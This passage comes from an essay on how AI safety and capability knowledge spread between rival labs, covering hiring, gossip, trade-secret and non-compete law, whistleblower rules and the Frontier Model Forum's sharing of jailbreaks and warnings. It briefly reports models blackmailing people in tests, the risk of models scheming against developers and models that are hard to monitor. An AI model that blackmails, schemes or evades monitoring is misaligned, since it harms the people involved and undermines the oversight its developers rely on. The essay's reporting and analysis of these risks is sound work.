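This contrast depends heavily on which moves became news. A junior safety researcher who joined Mistral or xAI would probably have attracted no attention. Lempel compiled a list of safety-relevant people who had left OpenAI since Anthropic's founding, but warned that it was incomplete and that readers shouldn't rely on it too much. A full count might show a more even spread.

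Not everyone in the table came from a rival lab. Carlsmith came from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, where he spent almost seven years and wrote public reports on whether AI systems might seek power or deceive their developers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) writes that his new job was to help design Claude's character and constitution. Other labs could still read his reports, but they could not also employ him.

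### A newcomer needs a team

Researchers can bring knowledge that their new employer never uses. Safety methods depend on other people more than many capability tricks do, because a test for dangerous behaviour achieves little unless somebody provides the computing power to run it and acts on the result.

Leike had these problems even at OpenAI, where he led the work. In 2023 the company promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. When he resigned, Leike said the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A new employee at a lab with no safety team could expect an even harder time getting support.

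OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff since it disbanded Leike's team. A later team, Mission Alignment, lasted until February 2026, and its former leader, Josh Achiam, resigned that July, according to Gizmodo. Days later, the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was also leaving. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on alignment, rule-based rewards and tests for dangerous capabilities.

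Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the safety teams now answer to a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. This shared oversight might make it easier to build a safety method into training, but also easier to drop one that slows research down. Frequent changes of leadership put unwritten knowledge at risk. Axios similarly says that research in general depends on institutional knowledge and on teams that stay together for a long time.

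Hiring a group may transfer more than hiring the same number of people one by one. Jumper's colleagues from AlphaFold could divide up a problem at Anthropic without first learning how each other worked. The safety researchers who followed Leike had the same advantage, and they joined a lab that already had a large safety team. A lab without a safety team would probably have to hire several people at once and give their leader some authority over releases.

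A safety researcher may also stop working on safety. Weng led safety systems at OpenAI before Heidecke did, and then helped found Thinking Machines. In the summer of 2026 The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Her safety experience may well influence that work, but a table of job moves can't show whether it does. Others leave the leading labs without joining a competitor. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers publicly resigned from both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026. A rival lab gains little from a resignation unless the researcher publishes, talks or takes another job in the field.

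### Secrets that fit into a conversation

Labs can learn from each other's staff without hiring them. Engineers at rival steel firms traded know-how over the telephone, and many AI insights are just as easy to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how such knowledge could leave a lab without permission. A file of model weights is enormous and can sit on a few guarded servers, whereas an insight may take only a few sentences to explain and may exist at the same time in code, in slides and in the memories of everyone who attended the presentation.

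The researchers listed 44 ways an outsider might obtain an insight, in nine categories that range from software weaknesses to suppliers and people. Most came from an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights. Six were new, mainly because people can pass on an insight in conversation, which they can't do with a weights file.

Twenty experts in AI and security took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They judged whether each route was feasible for five classes of adversary, from an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to a leading government with a thousand specialists. The researchers combined these yes-or-no answers into a five-point scale. The experts considered human routes highly feasible for every class, and the workshop participants consistently treated them as the top priority. Much of the danger comes from employees who reveal too much to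 a friend or in a conference talk without meaning any harm.

These ratings measure how easy a leak would be, which may be very different from how often leaks occur. The study also covers theft by criminals and governments, while a rival lab can usually get what it wants by hiring someone. Its definition of an insight covers techniques that improve a model, so it includes RLHF but would exclude a discovery that models deceive their testers.

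Even so, short safety insights, like short capability insights, should spread easily through conversation. OpenAI's advice not to reward or penalise a model's written reasoning is shorter than most capability insights and could be repeated many times without losing its meaning. A release procedure or a complicated training pipeline is hard to pass on this way, whether its purpose is safety or capability.

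The value of an insight also depends on who receives it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is of little use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to follow it, although that person could sell it to someone who has them. A safety method similarly needs a team that can use it, but a resale market seems unlikely for precautions that mainly protect the public.

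The main defence in the RAND report is compartmentalization, meaning that each employee learns only the parts of a project needed for their job. At the strictest levels, a lab would also restrict researchers' travel and communication. A lab that adopts such rules to protect its capability insights might also keep its safety researchers from sharing theirs. It could avoid some of this by deciding in advance which safety subjects its staff may discuss with other labs.

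### What insiders know that outsiders don't

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has estimated the value of inside information. He compares having a job at a frontier lab, with access to all the private information that comes with it, to having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know some number of months from now. His median guess is that the ball would have to see 2.5 months ahead to be as useful to him as the job in making AI go well.

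He reached this figure by judgement, estimating how much he was missing of what insiders know about each of three areas: safety work, the abilities of new models, and algorithms. The median answer from lab employees he had asked was similar, but he hadn't run a proper survey and said he wasn't very sure of the result.

Buck thinks insiders have their greatest advantage in safety, where they know much more than outsiders about how labs train current models to behave well, which problems come up and how staff fix them. Outsiders know little about how a lab combines this training with reinforcement learning for capability, a detail that could affect whether a model learns to scheme against its developers. Some employees told him that inside knowledge had moderately changed their view of the risk of misaligned models, though others said it had made little difference.

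Inside knowledge of new models seems less important to him. It used to provide a long head start, as with GPT-4, but competition now pushes labs to release models soon after testing them. He ranks algorithms last, partly because open-weight models reveal much about how developers train them.

The 2.5-month figure therefore measures how useful private information would be to one well-connected safety researcher, not how long a secret takes to leak. A competitor trying to build a better model would value the same information differently. Even a researcher at a rival lab is an outsider to the other lab's safety training.

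He also noticed that friends he knows through AI safety usually share only what their employers would approve of, while other researchers sometimes volunteer what seem to be important trade secrets. The safety researchers want to keep him well informed without betraying their employers' trust, and they probably also want to keep their influence inside the lab. If this is typical, capability insights spread more readily through gossip, because the people who know most about safety are the most careful about what they say.

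But this is only Buck's account. He spends his time with safety researchers, so he hears a lot from them that is useful but unremarkable, and he may remember the rare capability leak because it startled him. People may also be more open with someone at a small research group than with a competitor's employee.

His other observations suggest that gossip between labs is patchy. He often hears about one company from friends at another, but he knows of relatively little that was common knowledge across the frontier labs and hidden from the public. He has also heard that OpenAI, while developing its first reasoning models, wrongly assumed that other labs already knew about the method. A lab that can't tell what its rivals know may guard an insight they already have, or fail to warn them of a danger because it assumes they have heard about it.

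He expects the gap between insiders and outsiders to shrink in the near term as labs release models faster. If one lab later pulls far ahead by using AI to speed up its research, it would have less reason to release anything, and gossip might stop just when two months of progress mattered most.

### The safety field's informal network

Safety researchers have an advantage that could offset some of their discretion, because many belong to a community that is older than most of the labs and includes people who don't work for a lab. At Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, staff from several safety organisations share a building and meet visitors from the labs. The London Initiative for Safe AI provides a similar workplace in Britain. At either place, a researcher can describe a problem to someone who isn't selling a model.

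Fellowships also connect the labs. MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, pairs its fellows with mentors from frontier labs and independent groups. A fellow might learn a method from someone at DeepMind and later use it at Anthropic. But many fellows join Anthropic, so the programme may spread knowledge among mentors and fellows while further concentrating safety staff in one company.

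Online forums let people at rival labs disagree in public. In forum comments, Leo Gao and Steven Adler compared their experiences of publishing safety work at OpenAI, and Arthur Conmy corrected the count of DeepMind's papers. Their comments could be useful to readers they didn't know. Forum posts can also report small results quickly, although employees still have to leave out anything confidential. Carlsmith showed his post about changing jobs to the communications staff of both his old and new employers before he published it.

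People who leave a lab for an independent organisation may do more to spread safety knowledge than those who join a competitor. Beth Barnes worked on alignment at OpenAI before founding METR, which then promoted frontier safety policies to any lab willing to consider them. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Britain's AISI, which tests models from many developers. An engineer with a valuable capability insight has much less reason to take it to a charity or a government office, because neither trains frontier models.

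This network reaches some labs much better than others. It is strongest around San Francisco and London, and most of its discussions are in English. For example, the joint 2025 paper on keeping models' reasoning readable had no author from xAI, Mistral or a Chinese lab.

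## How do trade-secret, non-compete and confidentiality rules treat the two kinds of knowledge?

Researchers who move to a rival lab, or talk to friends there, may legally pass on much, but not all, of what they know. Trade-secret law protects some information wherever it ends up. A non-compete is a contract term that bars an employee from working for a rival for a time after leaving, so it can prevent the move. Confidentiality agreements limit what people may tell outsiders, whether or not they change jobs. Few of these rules mention AI safety, but they can still slow the spread of safety and capability insights by different amounts.

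### What counts as a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets in US federal courts. It covers almost any business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't easily work it out by proper means. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026), an article by a trade-secret lawyer, concludes that model weights and private training methods comfortably qualify.

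The owner must then prove misappropriation, meaning that the defendant wrongly acquired, disclosed or used the secret. It is lawful to discover the same thing independently or, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) explains, to reverse engineer a product. Lawyers quoted in that article expect AI to make more information easy to work out, which would leave less for the law to protect.

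The table applies these tests to two unpublished inventions: a trick that halves the computation needed to train a model, and a filter that stops a model from helping users make pathogens.

| Test | Training trick | Pathogen filter |
|---|---|---|
| Is it secret? | Yes, until someone publishes or rediscovers it | Yes, though users can learn something by seeing what it blocks |
| Did the owner protect it? | Yes, if few staff can see the code and all have signed confidentiality agreements | Same, but outside safety testers must sign too |
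| Could a rival profit from it? | Clearly | Perhaps |
| What would be misappropriation? | Copying the code before joining a rival | Same |

The Act has no separate category for safety knowledge, so the filter can be a trade secret on the same terms as the training trick. They are likely to differ only on the test of economic value. In the earlier example, a safety method costs a lab $10 million to adopt and earns it $4 million. A rival would turn the method down even if the owner gave it away, so the owner might struggle to show that anyone else could profit from it.

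A $15 million fine for not using the method would change this, because knowing the method could save a rival money. Rules that push labs to adopt safety methods may therefore help labs claim those methods as property. This is an inference from the wording of the Act, and even without a fine, a court might find enough value in the research costs a rival would save.

Findings fit the definition of a trade secret less well than methods do. If a lab discovers that its own model blackmails people in tests, secrecy protects the lab's reputation, but a rival couldn't easily make money from the fact. The lab would have a better trade-secret claim to the test questions that revealed the problem. Once it publishes a finding or a method, it keeps protection only for the details it left out of the paper.

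### Secrets and skills

Employees may take their general skills to a new job. In *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), a California appeals court refused to let a company sue over former employees' use of their own knowledge, reasoning that this would amount to imposing a non-compete on them after they had left. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, a collection of articles from Tishler's law firm, describes the case as one of the strongest defences for a company that hires a rival's staff.

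However, memory alone is no defence, because an engineer who memorises a secret formula and writes it down at a new employer has still disclosed it. For a researcher who built a pathogen filter, general experience in training classifiers is a skill, while the filter's exact rules and settings are probably secrets. The knowledge that four earlier designs failed is harder to classify. Courts can treat the results of failed experiments as a trade secret, because they save a rival from repeating the same failures. But a good engineer can hardly forget those results, and knowing them is a large part of what makes an experienced person worth hiring.

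Some American courts go further and block an employee from taking a new job that would inevitably lead them to use the old employer's secrets. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order that had kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at Quaker Oats for about five months. California rejects this idea. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that a company suing under California law must show that the defendant actually acquired, disclosed or used the secret; possessing it isn't enough, however similar the two jobs are.

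### Non-competes in California and Britain

California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. Two laws that took effect in January 2024, SB 699 and AB 1076, extended the ban to agreements signed in other states, let employees sue over non-competes, and required employers to tell staff that existing ones were void. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a researcher can generally move from one to the other without a waiting period.

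The Federal Trade Commission tried to introduce a similar rule nationwide in April 2024, when it voted three to two to ban nearly all non-competes. It estimated that these bound about 30 million American workers. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule that August, two weeks before it would have taken effect, holding that the agency had no power to issue it. The agency abandoned its appeal in September 2025 and said it would challenge unfair non-competes case by case. State law therefore still mostly decides whether a non-compete is enforceable.

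British courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind used non-competes for some staff in Britain. They lasted six months for some developers working on Google's Gemini models and up to a year for some senior researchers, who were still paid. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher then at Microsoft, wrote that someone contacted him every week in despair about escaping these terms. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

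Rivals usually match a leading model's scores well within a year, so much of what a departing DeepMind researcher knows about improving models could be out of date by the time a year-long non-compete ends. Their safety knowledge might stay useful for longer, but the new lab would have to wait just as long for it. In 2023 the British government proposed capping non-competes at three months, which would have protected much less of a typical lead.

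### What non-competes do to the spread of knowledge

Gilson (1999) argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* that California's ban on non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology cluster along Route 128 near Boston. The regional economist AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed Silicon Valley's success to its more open culture. The two regions had similar numbers of technology jobs in 1975, but Silicon Valley added about 150,000 over the next 15 years, three times as many as Route 128.

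Gilson thought the law could explain the difference in culture. Massachusetts enforced non-competes that typically lasted one or two years, long enough for an engineer's knowledge to lose much of its value, so engineers tended to stay. In California they could leave, so companies came to accept losing some know-how to their neighbours and gained some from them in return. Gilson didn't expect trade-secret law to stop this exchange, because such cases are expensive and hard to prove.

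The two regions differ in many ways besides their contract law, so comparing them can't show what caused the growth. Michigan offers a better test. In 1985 its legislature repealed a 1905 ban on non-competes, apparently by accident while reforming antitrust law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to track inventors between employers, and compared the change in their mobility in Michigan with the change in other states that still didn't enforce non-competes.

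Job changes by Michigan inventors fell by about 8 per cent relative to the other states. If 20 in every 100 inventors would otherwise have moved, that would mean 18 or 19 did. The effect was roughly twice as large for inventors with narrow specialities or skills particular to one firm. Safety researchers may resemble these specialists, since fewer companies do their kind of work. If so, non-competes would limit their job changes more than those of other AI researchers, though no study has tested this.

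Most later research supports the same conclusion. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that Hawaii's 2015 ban on non-competes in technology businesses raised job changes by 11 per cent and the pay of new hires by 4 per cent. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that Michigan's change drove inventors to states that didn't enforce non-competes. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) estimated that a typical increase in how strictly a state enforces non-competes led to 16 to 19 per cent fewer patents over the following ten years.

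The main counterargument is that a company invests more in research and training when it can keep the results. In *The Case for Noncompetes*, Barnett and Sichelman (2020) dispute several of the studies, including the one on Michigan. They also point out that Californian companies have other ways to keep staff, such as shares that employees forfeit if they leave early.

All of these studies measure job moves, pay or patents. A patent might describe a technique for cheaper training, but almost certainly not an incident procedure.

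### The lawsuits over AI secrets

A company that can't stop an engineer from joining a rival can still sue over what the engineer takes. American companies filed 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, the most since the 2016 Act and about 20 per cent more than in 2024. Beck Reed Riden cites a study in which the apparent link between California's ban on non-competes and its many cases faded after the researchers adjusted for state population, though lawyers often assume that the ban drives those cases.

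In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. xAI alleged that Li resigned three days after selling about $7 million in shares, and later admitted in writing to taking secrets about Grok, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). A judge temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer. At the hearing, Li's lawyer worried that the order might force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

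xAI sued OpenAI the following month and lost twice. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but to no misconduct by OpenAI itself (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). Li's case also illustrated an awkward side effect of xAI's earlier success. Because the order had kept him from starting work, OpenAI had never had the chance to use his knowledge on the job.

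xAI then narrowed its claim to a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, in which he allegedly revealed how xAI had trained Grok 4. Lin dismissed this version in June, and Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she thought it would be futile for xAI to continue. She held that OpenAI had at most received the information passively, which isn't misappropriation. She also worried that a ruling for xAI could expose employers to lawsuits whenever they ask candidates about past work, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay about $1 million of its legal fees (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*).

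The ruling protects a lab that hears a rival's secrets without asking for them, but a candidate who volunteers them may still be liable. Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, alleges much more active conduct, such as asking recruits to bring prototypes and parts to interviews. The suit concerns hardware, not AI models, but it suggests what a stronger case against a lab might look like.

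Even if xAI had got further, it would have had trouble proving that OpenAI used its secrets. In *WeRide v. Huang*, an earlier case about self-driving cars, the court accepted speed as evidence. The defendants had shown advanced driving abilities ten weeks after their engineer left WeRide, and an expert thought nobody could have developed them independently in that time. This argument would be harder to make about language models. DeepSeek also took about ten weeks to follow OpenAI's o1-preview with a reasoning model, but it may have been working on the idea for much longer.

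A stolen safety filter might be easier to recognise than a stolen training trick. In another software case, a judge let the claim proceed because the defendant's products had the same peculiar bugs as the plaintiff's. Two filters that wrongly blocked the same odd set of harmless questions could also raise a suspicion of copying, whereas a training trick may leave nothing so distinctive in the finished model.

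Of these cases, only that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, reached a criminal trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account, according to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large models. Meanwhile, Ding founded an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could copy and adapt Google's technology.

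A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but upheld the theft convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and not enough to prove that Ding had deliberately worked with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him, including his company.

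### Is distillation theft?

A lab that trains on a rival model's answers doesn't need to hire anyone or copy any files. As of May 2026, Tishler had found no published court decision on whether this breaches trade-secret law, and in June she told The New York Times that the question was still unclear.

The case for letting a lab learn from a rival's model by questioning it rests on reverse engineering. A company that buys a rival's product may take it apart to see how it works, and a lab that pays to question a model seems to be doing something similar. The developer has also chosen to give its customers each answer.

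The opposing argument is that the developer sells answers but withholds the model. Someone who collects millions of answers can reconstruct abilities that cost billions of dollars to develop. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic says that three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions. A court would still have to decide whether breaking such terms turns lawful reverse engineering into misappropriation.

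The closest precedent for distillation is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote, because no person could have gathered so many by hand. Courts could apply the same reasoning to distillation.

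American labs may have distilled rivals' models too. Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and called it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Validation also involves asking a rival's model many questions and saving the answers, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether those answers were later used in training.

A ban on distillation would mainly slow the spread of capability insights, or at least of the abilities they produce, because distillation transfers few safeguards. But a badly drafted ban could also hinder safety research. Anthropic had to query its rivals' models to learn that they too would blackmail people. Such tests need far fewer answers than distillation does, so a careful court could easily tell the two apart.

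### Has anyone sued over safety knowledge?

At least one trade-secret complaint has included safety knowledge. In October 2025, xAI listed its "proprietary safety tuning protocols" among the secrets it accused OpenAI of taking, according to Beck Reed Riden's summary. The long list also included Grok's source code, data-centre designs and supplier prices. Judge Lin dismissed the case without deciding whether the protocols qualified as trade secrets, so the case shows only that a lab was willing to claim them as secrets.

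None of the other cases centered on safety methods, and law firms don't seem to expect many such disputes. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk's advice to AI companies, lists code, model designs, training data, optimization methods and deployment strategies as typical secrets but doesn't mention safety. In a lawsuit brought in June 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleged that xAI had fired him for complaining about Grok's risks (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)), but he didn't accuse anyone of taking a secret.

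Labs publish many of their safety methods, so they have fewer safety secrets to sue over. Suing over a safety method would also embarrass a lab in a way that suing over a training trick would not. A lab that sued a rival for copying a pathogen filter, for example, would have to explain in public why it wanted fewer companies to use the filter.

### Confidentiality agreements and the right to warn

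A confidentiality agreement can cover information that has no commercial value, so it can stop an employee from discussing a finding that wouldn't count as a trade secret. Some agreements also forbid criticism. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on the risks of advanced AI, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

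Sam Altman apologised. The company said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and wouldn't do so, and it released most former employees from the promise. A lab can still discourage people from speaking without enforcing a contract against anyone, because employees who can't risk losing their shares will keep quiet rather than find out whether the threat is real.

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they asked labs not to punish staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that labs should be able to protect their trade secrets. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws mostly protect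 people who report illegal acts, and many dangerous things a lab might do were still legal.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An engineer who believes a lawful training method is dangerous can't rely on this immunity. The Act also protects disclosures in court papers filed under seal. Employers have to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee they failed to tell.

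California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even when the lab has broken no law. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. In the European Union, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

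| Who hears the warning | What the law offers the employee |
|---|---|
| A government official or lawyer, in confidence | Immunity for disclosing a trade secret, if the purpose is to report a suspected violation of the law |
| California's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager | Protection from retaliation under SB 53, for covered staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 |
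| An outside evaluator | No special protection; the lab's agreement with the evaluator decides what staff may share |
| A rival lab | No special protection |

A warning to the attorney general may prevent a disaster at one company. But if the danger comes from a method that several labs use, engineers at those labs need to hear about it too, and none of these laws gives an employee the right to tell them.

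The laws that require labs to publish safety documents also let them withhold some information. Under SB 53, a developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act also allows labs to remove trade secrets. A lab could therefore publish its policy on dangerous biological knowledge while withholding details of the filter that enforces it. Readers would know that something was missing, but not whether it could have helped another lab make its models safer.

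Contracts can sometimes handle this better than statutes. METR let the labs in its first Frontier Risk Report approve which private evidence it disclosed, but gave them no editorial control. When METR's researchers investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, they said publicly that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the statement, which let readers judge how much the missing material mattered even though they couldn't see it.

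### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

That investigation became part of a dispute over how much OpenAI's staff could tell outsiders. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (1 October 2026) reported that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, had left the company. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation, and Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable.

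OpenAI said it had dismissed the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", after a thorough investigation found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), which carried the Associated Press's account, OpenAI didn't give more specific reasons.

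Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that they had acted within the norms of the time. Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. Wang had already asked OpenAI to remove her access to an executive's inbox when she accidentally opened a sensitive email there, and she had reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story to The Information about models that are harder to monitor.

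Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. Both accounts could be partly true. According to the researchers' letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, so they may have followed the usual practice and still broken a written rule. SB 53 doesn't obviously help them, because it protects reports to authorities and responsible managers, and they don't accuse OpenAI of violating it in their letter.

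OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a document on future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. Zvi Mowshowitz summarised this account in *OpenAI #8* and cautioned that it was only Aschenbrenner's side.

Staff outside safety face accusations of this kind too. In January 2026 the start-up Thinking Machines fired its co-founder Barret Zoph, and sources told Wired that he had allegedly shared confidential information with competitors. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI hired him anyway and told its staff that it didn't share the start-up's concerns. Zoph could move because his skills were valuable to a competitor. A safety researcher accused of telling an evaluator too much may also find another job, but one where they could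 continue the same investigation would be harder to find.

The October dismissals probably discourage others from sharing, whoever is right about them. Korbak and Balesni helped write the joint 2025 paper on readable reasoning, one of the clearest examples of safety researchers at rival companies working together. Their letter asks OpenAI to state how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. Until a lab explains this, a cautious employee will share less than the rules permit, because they could lose their job over a mistake.

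### Which kind of knowledge does the law slow more?

Trade-secret law probably slows capability insights more, because their commercial value is easier to prove and companies have more reason to sue over them. In California, however, it slows neither kind much. Researchers can change employers freely and take their skills with them, and xAI's defeats show how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible for anything else they bring.

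Confidentiality rules probably slow the spread of safety insights more than capability insights. A rival that wants a capability insight can hire someone who has it by offering a large salary, and that person can legally bring much of the knowledge with them. Many safety insights spread only if someone chooses to share them while still employed, either with an evaluator or with a competitor who hasn't asked. That person needs permission, gains little by sharing and may lose their job. Buck's impression that his friends in AI safety are unusually careful with secrets is consistent with this, but nobody has measured how many safety warnings confidentiality rules prevent.

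The law rarely forces a lab to keep safety knowledge secret. The owner of a trade secret can disclose it, and a company can release its staff from a confidentiality agreement for particular subjects. Antitrust law limits some agreements between competitors, but it doesn't stop a lab from publishing a safety method or publicly warning about a danger. Most of the delay therefore comes from how labs choose to use their legal rights.

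## What do rival labs share on purpose?

Six American companies have voluntarily made a standing agreement to tell each other about certain dangers in their models. They share this information through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and which Amazon and Meta later joined. Papers, job moves and gossip spread both safety and capability insights, but the companies designed this channel only for safety.

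### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

All the members had signed by March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Their lawyers and technical staff had spent about a year working out what they could safely tell each other. Sharing is voluntary and covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.
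- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who might be behind them and what traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting without human control.

These categories cover dangers more than fixes. Suppose Lab A finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a pathogen. It can send the prompt to Lab B, which can test it the same afternoon. If the prompt works there too, Lab B knows it has a problem but still has to build a fix. Lab A may already have built one, but it has no duty to explain it.

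The labs do share some remedies. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". They had also used the agreement to draft guidance, with test data, on how models should answer questions that could help either a researcher or an attacker.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine ways members may use the information they receive, including improving safeguards, designing tests, and training models to close known safety gaps. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements across its member firms, but doesn't say what they were. It also gives no figures for how much the companies shared and doesn't say which contributed most.

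Outsiders therefore can't tell whether labs exchange warnings often or only occasionally. Keeping their contents secret makes sense, because a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. Publishing how many warnings labs sent, and how many led to a fix, would be much less risky.

Von Hippel's model of know-how trading predicts that rivals will share warnings like these more readily than an effective safeguard that corporate customers would pay for. But warnings about dangerous capabilities could help rivals build those capabilities. If a lab tells its competitors that an unreleased model can find unknown security flaws, they learn that such a model is possible, and their engineers can't forget this even though the agreement lets them use the warning only for safety.

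The agreement leaves out many of the labs that might need it most. SpaceXAI isn't a member of the Forum, nor is any Chinese lab, European lab or small start-up. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier companies.

### Cooperation against distillation

In April 2026, leading American labs reportedly began sharing information about competitors that distil their models. They were mainly protecting their capabilities. A competitor that spreads its questions across three companies may look like an ordinary customer to each, so by sharing information the companies can find a pattern that none would see alone.

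Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) lists information the companies could usefully compare, such as account details, network addresses and coded fingerprints of prompts. But the cooperation doesn't seem to have gone far. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. They hadn't discussed how to counter it.

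The labs were surprisingly timid about protecting their own products, possibly because the obvious response is for all of them to refuse the same customer, which could look like an illegal boycott. Swapping jailbreaks doesn't deprive any customer of anything, so in this case the law may have discouraged labs from protecting capabilities more than from exchanging safety knowledge.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

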